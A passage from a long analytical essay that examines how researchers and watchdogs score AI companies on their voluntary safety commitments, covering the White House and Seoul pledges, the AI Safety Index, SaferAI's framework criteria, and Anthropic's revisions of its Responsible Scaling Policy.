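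Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. One constructive step was enough to earn the point on protecting children. Meta got it for working with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On the seventh commitment overall, Google scored 100%, Meta 75% and Anthropic 50%. The researchers questioned whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

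### How the scorers searched and disagreed

Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They first collected the main documents by hand. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more on every combination of company and question, and checked the pages it found. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

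For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model at the end of 2024. This is a sensible simplification, but the first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023. For companies that signed in September, the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than their own most advanced model at the time.

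Two of the four researchers separately judged all 480 items and gave a source and a quotation for each verdict. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four discussed the other 117 until they reached a decision. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Roughly half of the final verdicts were passes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, and 75.6% is about midway between that and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded commitments and from differences in how much detail companies published.

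Wang and colleagues also developed their criteria as they went along, in response to these disagreements, so they risked fitting the standard to the evidence. But they published a reason for every score, so anyone who prefers a different standard can rescore the companies.

Their method includes no step for companies to respond before publication, though other scorekeepers did ask companies for responses. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon to ask for a statement on its progress on the same commitments and gave it about four weeks to reply. Earlier that year, according to Wang and colleagues, a journalist at MIT Technology Review had contacted the first seven signatories and received answers from six.

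Giving companies a chance to respond could have settled some close cases. Anthropic, for instance, lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention access to model weights. The scorers might have resolved this by emailing Anthropic, and they could have kept their rule about public evidence by asking it to publish its answer.

However, a company's reply does not prove that it met a commitment, and in the full version of the study, Wang and colleagues describe disagreeing with companies' own accounts. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a program that pays people who find security flaws, without specifying that the program covered its AI systems.

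### The scores, and questions that did not apply

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic got 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

The averages for the eight commitments varied much more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
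| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% for labelling is misleading because half of the 16 companies had no model that generated sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

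The published paper also gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes entirely from how Palantir, a data analysis company, is scored. The detailed score sheet passes it on all three questions because, as far as the scorers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The 17% average counts those three questions as failures. Leaving Palantir out, which seems fairer than either, gives 18%.

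Meta got three zeros on the weight-security questions. These questions mattered less for Meta than for OpenAI, because the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights and Meta lets anyone download its flagship Llama models. They still applied to Meta, which had to protect each model until release.

Default passes affect the overall scores too. Seven of Palantir's 14 points are for questions that did not apply to it. Removing all such questions lowers the average for the 16 companies from 53% to about 50%. Giving equal weight to each commitment, instead of each question, lowers it to 49% and puts Microsoft ahead of Google. These choices don't change the general picture, but they affect whether the average can be described as "more than half".

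The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The scoring method could account for up to seven of the 34 percentage points between the groups, because membership was the evidence for two of the points on sharing information.

### When silence counts as failure

A zero means the search found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

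They defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made these promises in public and had often spoken in favor of transparency. One of the commitments' three stated aims was to earn the public's trust. The rule also treats companies alike, and any company can raise its score by publishing more. If scorers gave companies the benefit of the doubt instead, a company that did nothing and kept quiet would get a full score.

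The most serious objection concerns the security of model weights. A detailed description of how a company guards its weights would help thieves, and a description of how it monitors for disloyal employees would help those employees avoid detection. The company may also lack the right to release some information that came from a government or another company. A low score for weight security could therefore reflect careful security rather than neglect.

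That is a good reason not to publish details, but the three questions are only about whether certain protections exist. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk program, and OpenAI described a service that controls internal access to its weights. Neither disclosure seems likely to help a thief much. For each question on weight security, the evidence was enough for at least one company to pass, so Wang and colleagues argue that others could disclose more without giving up security.

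An auditor could also inspect the details privately and publish only the verdict. The 2023 commitments included no such arrangement. Duball reported that the White House accord of September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", focuses on independent audits. Five of its six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments. The audits will help outside scorekeepers only if the verdicts become public.

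A better scoring system would have separate labels for "not kept", "not shown" and "not applicable". The entries below are from the study's score sheet, and the last column shows how such a system might label them.

| Company and question | What the scorers found | Score | More precise verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: program to detect insider threats | No evidence | 0 | Not shown |
| Anthropic: limits on access to weights | Access controls, but no specific mention of weights | 0 | Not shown |
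| Meta: reporting the results of adversarial testing | Methods published, but not results | 0 | Not kept, if the model was in scope |
| Palantir: security of weights | Not known to develop frontier models | 1 | Not applicable |
| Meta: protecting children | Partnerships, but also encryption that prevents detection | 1 | Kept in part |

Meta promised to publish its test results, so their absence is a different kind of failure from OpenAI's missing insider-threat program. Of the study's 224 zeros, 40 concern public reporting, where publishing nothing is usually a breach. For the other 184, readers can't tell from the zero alone whether the company did too little or just published too little.

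Readers easily confuse what companies disclose with what they do. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science for governments, cites a study whose findings match those of Wang and colleagues. The update reports that companies "inconsistently fulfilled" their voluntary commitments and showed the "lowest commitment" to securing weights. Wang and colleagues had measured how much companies disclosed about securing them.

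### Did the White House promises change anything?

Even a company with a perfect score might have behaved the same way without signing. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company selling a new model will advertise the model's abilities anyway.

Some of the evidence predates the promises. The search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did. In the full score sheet, two of Meta's 20 points, for a climate partnership and a free course on AI, rest on documents from 2022. Both activities fit the wording of the commitments, so the points can be defended as a measure of whether Meta was doing what it promised, but the activities can't have resulted from a promise Meta made in July 2023.

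The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. They suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely.

A scorekeeper could test whether the promises had an effect by answering the same 30 questions for June 2023 and for similar companies that never signed. Suppose the signatories' scores had risen from 40% to 53% by the end of 2024. If the other companies' scores had risen from 20% to 33% over the same period, the promises would appear to have made no difference. If they had stayed at 20%, the case for an effect would be much stronger, though companies that choose to sign may have been planning to improve anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies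 report on their actions, for example six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

The commitments may also have been useful in ways a company's score would not reflect. Several people told the news site Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. The commitments also let policymakers see how possible future rules might work in practice.

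### The Seoul promise and its deadline

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit began on February 10, 2025.

Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, describe how it would keep risks below them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

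This avoids much of the difficulty with silence, because a company that published no framework by the deadline had broken the promise, whatever it was doing in private. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share such details with their governments or other trusted parties. The exception is a reasonable compromise on security, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company that publishes nothing about a protection is using the exception or has no protection.

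METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that three of the 16 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies, so those three were almost certain to pass the basic test of having a framework. The UK government allowed for existing policies in its announcement, which asked companies for frameworks "where they have not done so already".

Other companies waited until the deadline was close, including Meta, which published its framework in the days before the summit. By March 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, and more than half of the twelve or so frameworks that existed later that year dated from 2025. So at least seven probably appeared within about three months, around the time of the summit. This timing is better evidence that a promise changed behavior than anything in the White House scores. Companies may also have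 been preparing for regulation, but that would explain the timing less well.

METR's count was still twelve in December 2025, so the companies that had not published within a few weeks of the deadline seem not to have done so later that year.

Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then. The UK government added names to its list as late as February 7, 2025, three days before the summit. The position in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, was as follows:

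| Status | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Not published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarized its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. METR described both cases without deciding whether they met the commitment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) was stricter and reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to honor it. Both accounts are accurate, but a headline based on METR's list could report six or eight missing frameworks, depending on how it treated IBM and Samsung.

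California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it. Mistral, one of the companies without a framework on METR's 2025 list, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety more broadly.

### Whether a framework exists, and what is in it

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also monitors changes to policy pages, judged the frameworks by their content. According to its press release (The Midas Project, 2025), ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment nine days after the deadline. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. METR's list also shows no framework for six of the original signatories, so the Fs probably went to those companies.

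The ten also included Meta and xAI, although METR lists both as having published frameworks. Ten of the 16 companies therefore pass if they only need to have a framework, but at most six meet the Midas Project's standard. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. Its grades depend on judgment, and the tracker's creator advised readers not to take them too seriously.

METR has also examined the frameworks' contents, recording which elements are present without grading them. The figures in the next table come from the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, except for the last row, which combines three of the report's lists.

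| Test | Companies that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Has published a framework | 12 |
| Framework sets capability thresholds | 9 |
| Framework has conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Framework has conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Framework has all three of these elements | 6 |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sixty percent of signatories kept the promise by the first test and 30% by the last, although both tests use the same twelve documents. The frameworks from Cohere and Nvidia, for example, count fully in the first row, but Cohere's has none of the three elements and Nvidia's has only the conditions for halting development. Both frameworks concentrate on risks in particular areas of use instead of only on catastrophes.

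Two frameworks can also cover the same element with commitments of very different strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in its framework. Microsoft's highest risk level for weapons depends partly on whether a model gives an expert "meaningful uplift", which two careful evaluators could judge differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that such vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

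Checking whether a document exists is quick, and two scorers will nearly always agree, apart from unusual cases like IBM and Samsung. But a company can pass with a document that commits it to very little. Judging the content gives more useful information but leads to more disputes. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of the White House items. A scorekeeper can publish the two results separately, so that readers who reject the grades still have a reliable list of which companies published a document.

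Both results also need a date, because companies revise their policies. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from that year. In July 2026, according to Axios, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. METR's December 2025 table lists all four as having conditions for halting development, so it may not describe their current policies.

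A company with a strong safety framework may not follow it. Soon after the Seoul summit, the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies were following them. A year later, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it was often still unclear whether companies followed their frameworks, and proposed that outside reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

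## Letter grades for whole companies: the AI Safety Index

A company can publish a good safety framework and still be careless in other ways, so some scorekeepers try to judge each company as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades for safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July.

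### How the institute produces a grade

The institute chose the companies mainly by their models' rank on the Arena leaderboard, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators, such as how a company handles the military use of its AI, are broader than the yes-or-no questions Wang and colleagues used for the White House commitments.

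| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what it covers | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety test scores, incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Quality of the published framework | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
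| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on AI laws | B+ |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as company policies, test results and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a survey about matters they rarely disclose, including their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

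Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, read the evidence and gave each company one letter grade for each domain they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to points (A is 4, B is 3, C is 2, D is 1 and F is 0), with a plus or minus changing the score by about 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' scores in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

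### The grades

The next table compares the results with those from December in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
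| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | |

The letter grades make some tiny changes look important. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. If four reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer giving OpenAI a C instead of a B-minus in one domain would cause a drop of that size. The institute printed OpenAI's grade as a C in its tables and a C+ in one sentence of the results.

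Ranks can also be misleading when scores are close. In Winter 2025, the five companies behind the top three were within 0.2 points of each other, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The institute and Axios both reported that xAI had since fallen from fourth place to seventh. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more, but DeepSeek dropped only from seventh to eighth.

An overall grade also combines very different things. Anthropic's C+ averages equally weighted domain grades, including a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. In Winter 2025 the institute called existential safety the sector's "core structural failure". If that domain counted for half of the total, Anthropic would get about a C, judging by the published letter grades, but would still rank first.

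### Meta's safety framework, from evidence to grade

Meta's grade for its safety framework is a good example of how the process works. Meta had published a new version in April 2026, and the institute's staff summarized it for the reviewers under four indicators:

| Indicator | What the staff reported about Meta |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control; holds workshops with experts to look for new threats |
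| Risk analysis and evaluation | Uses test results to set some thresholds for cyberattacks; discloses no specific thresholds for chemical and biological risks |
| Risk treatment | Lists safeguards for each risk, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests |
| Risk governance | Chief AI officer approves releases; no audit described; board's power over releases unclear |

On the grading sheet's scale, a B requires defined thresholds and oversight, with only minor gaps. A C is for a "basic framework" that covers risks and safeguards but "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail". The staff's summary of Meta's policy fits the description of a C fairly well. The reviewers' average grade was a C-, up from a D+ in Winter 2025. They praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but criticized its undisclosed thresholds and its treatment of chemical and biological risks.

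Readers can follow the reasoning this far, but they can't see how much the reviewers agreed. Grades of C, C and D+ average 1.77, which is a C-minus, and so do grades of B, D+ and D. Three reviewers who all consider the framework mediocre can therefore produce the same grade as one who considers it good and two who consider it poor. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without revealing who gave them. It could also publish how many reviewers graded each domain. In Winter 2025 it required at least three, but the 2026 methodology doesn't mention a minimum.

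### Good practice and kept promises

The grades reflect how a company's practices compare with what the reviewers think they should be, not whether the company kept its promises. At Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework, while DeepSeek made no such promise. Neither has published one, and both got an F for safety frameworks. A scorekeeper of commitments would record a broken promise only for Mistral.

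A company's grade can rise after it weakens a promise. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer complained that the company's retreat from a unilateral pledge to pause had undermined such frameworks everywhere. The reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for detailed thresholds and for committing to outside reviews, so the higher grade may be a fair judgment of the framework as a whole, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises.

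The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, because companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that their official reports are true. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it doesn't assess how well companies protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

### Comparing one edition with the next

The institute keeps most of its indicators the same so that readers can follow companies over time. For Summer 2026 it kept all 35 from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both new indicators belong to the current-harms domain, so grades in that domain are harder to compare with earlier ones. Meta's fell from D+ to D-, for example, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The previous edition had no indicator for incidents, so it is hard to know how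 much of the drop reflects worse behavior rather than the new indicator.

The panel also changed, with two of the eight reviewers leaving and one joining. If four people graded each domain and a newcomer were a full grade stricter than the person she replaced, every company she graded would lose a quarter of a point in that domain without having changed anything. Seven of the eight companies' overall scores fell in Summer 2026, which could be because safety practices got worse or because the panel got stricter. The institute could help separate these explanations by reporting the six returning reviewers' average grades in the five domains whose indicators did not change.

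Some of the score changes may also reflect what Meta and xAI told the institute rather than what they did. Meta skipped the Winter 2025 survey but answered the next one, and it was the only company whose score rose. xAI's score fell by half a point after it answered the Winter 2025 survey and skipped the next. Survey responses can't fully explain the changes, though, because DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell even more than xAI's.

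Over three editions, the top scores have been steadier than the bottom ones. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition and has stayed within 0.03 points of that since. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47, in about a year. It rose in the edition where the institute first gave reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation, and Z.ai's score rose by half a point in the same edition. The summary may well have made the grades fairer, but if so, the two companies' scores rose at least partly because the method had changed.

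### A scorekeeper that also campaigns

The institute has its own positions on AI policy. In October 2025 it issued the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Two months later, the institute published an edition of the index that included endorsement of the statement as an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey.

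The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend, because the institute publishes the answers in full, so a company that responds is sharing more information. Counting whether a company endorses the statement is harder to defend, because a company could take every precaution the reviewers want and still think a ban is bad policy.

These two indicators can move an overall score only slightly, because they are two of ten in a domain that makes up a sixth of the total. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 points. That is much less than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could matter among lower-ranked companies. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. xAI missed a D-minus by 0.05 points, and an A instead of an F for answering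 the survey would have added about 0.07 with equal weights. Since the reviewers chose their own weights, outsiders can't tell whether either indicator changed these results.

The grading scale for the same domain gives policy views more influence. To earn an A, a company must disclose a lot and advocate "for stronger safety and accountability standards". A company that published everything but lobbied against a safety law would not earn an A. It may be reasonable to hold lobbying against a company, but readers who see only the domain's short name on the scorecard, and not its full name, "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", would not expect the grade to include lobbying.

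The institute's main safeguard is that outsiders do the grading. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also used the same search methods for every company, published the evidence the reviewers saw, and provides an address for corrections. This makes factual errors fairly easy to find. The institute still chooses the indicators and the reviewers, and its staff write the summaries. These are mostly descriptive, but in the one on existential safety, the staff told reviewers that Anthropic had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". It would have been better to leave that judgment to the reviewers.

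Some reviewers have strong public positions too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, another reviewer, calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index. He may have concluded this from the evidence, and an opinion is not a financial conflict. Still, the grades would persuade more people if the institute made sure its panel included skeptics of catastrophic risk.

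The Future of Life Institute states in its two-page summary that its aim is "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Companies have said little in public about their grades. When a journalist asked for comment on an earlier edition, xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was an early supporter of the institute, according to the same story, but his company did not receive a good grade. Companies can add information through the survey, but the institute's methodology has no step for them to check the staff's summaries before the reviewers see them.

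### Twelve frameworks against fixed criteria

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks without a panel. They gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that didn't mention a practice got 0%, one that partially addressed it got 25%, and only an exemplary one could get 100%. Each criterion had a fixed weight, the same for every company.

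The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not just due to an impossible standard. That figure is probably a little too high, because the highest of twelve scores on a criterion may reflect a generous scorer, much as the best of the 27 variants on Chatbot Arena benefited from luck.

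The institute graded five of the same companies' frameworks at about the same time, in its Winter 2025 edition:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Index grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D+ |

Both methods put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. This is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would provide, because the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI. The methods differ mainly on Google DeepMind, which scored one percentage point below Meta on the fixed criteria but a full letter grade above it in the index.

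Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework has concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They add that other assessments also consider things like safety research. But the institute grades safety research in a separate domain, so this shouldn't explain much of the gap. More likely, the reviewers weighed the contents of the frameworks differently, or their general opinion of each company influenced them.

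Scores based on fixed criteria are easier for others to check and repeat. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who thinks Meta's scores are too high can change them and recalculate the total. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, a conflict of interest. G42 came third with 24%, and the published reasoning lets readers check whether it deserved its points. Two careful people could still disagree under these criteria on whether a framework addresses something "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Wang and colleagues reported how often their scorers initially disagreed, but Stelling and colleagues give no such figure in describing their process.

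Fixed criteria are also easier to game, because a company can add a sentence for each one. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. They also took commitments at face value, although they noted that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. An expert who knows about such a lapse can lower the grade. Companies can also try to impress experts, for example by publishing a lot of safety research, but this requires doing the research.

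The institute's reviewers could also consider much more than documents. They gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of minors, a problem that reading xAI's framework would not reveal. But Stelling and colleagues scored seven companies that the index leaves out, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

The institute could get some of the advantages of fixed criteria if it asked its reviewers to grade every indicator and published the weights. A reviewer who covered all nine companies in every domain would then give 333 grades instead of 54. But readers who object to the Superintelligence Statement could remove that indicator and recalculate the grades, and those comparing two editions could leave out the indicators that had changed.

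## Safety policies that companies rewrite or interpret for themselves

Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its safety framework in 2026, the same year its grade for the framework rose in the AI Safety Index. The index doesn't grade whether companies keep their promises, but a scorekeeper of commitments has to decide how to record one that a company has dropped. The scorekeeper faces a similar problem when a company leaves its policy unchanged but interprets it more narrowly than critics do, as OpenAI did in February 2026.

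### The pause commitment and nine versions of a policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it required better security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if it could build them but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

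Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting "unilaterally".

The 2023 policy also required Anthropic's board to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it. It expected most updates to be "incremental". It could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

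The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, the same number METR counted in November 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Pause commitment; tests for dangerous abilities at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Interval between tests extended to six months |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
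| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
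| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Some of the smaller updates also withdrew commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained ASL-3 models. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, and turned on its ASL-3 safeguards two months later. Anthropic stated explicitly in the policy's change log that it had decided not to keep the promise. In the summary on its web page, Anthropic (2026), it described the same update as minor and mentioned only the replacement commitment.

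### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That sentence is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, compared the old and new policies in detail. These are the main differences:

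| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Removed; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more dangerous models | Removed as a requirement; now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | Removed; a single, higher threshold for AI research |
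| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |
| Compliance officer and anonymous staff reports | Required | Kept |
| Overall assessments of risk | No regular schedule | Added: a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety Roadmap | None | Added: public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic changed the starting point for its future protections, though Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strict safeguards and might relax them if competitors were less careful. Now it starts with weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

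Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both quite narrow. In one, it has a model that could dramatically speed up research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither applies if several companies are in a close race and one of them is careless. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

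The new documents give outsiders more to check. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Roadmap's goals are easier to score than "adequate safeguards", but they can be very easy to meet. On April 2, after 37 days, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them, which were to launch some ambitious security projects and to finish an internal report.

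### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, so that its own response would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low but still couldn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also done less than Anthropic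 hoped, and one company might not be able to build some of the stricter safeguards alone.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes another problem with the old policy. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. This pressure is a good argument against attaching a severe penalty to a test that the company grades itself, and a reason for outsiders to be less confident in the decisions Anthropic made under the old policy.

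On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the new model's potential for sabotage anyway, so the change may not have been an attempt to avoid the threshold, despite the suspicious timing.

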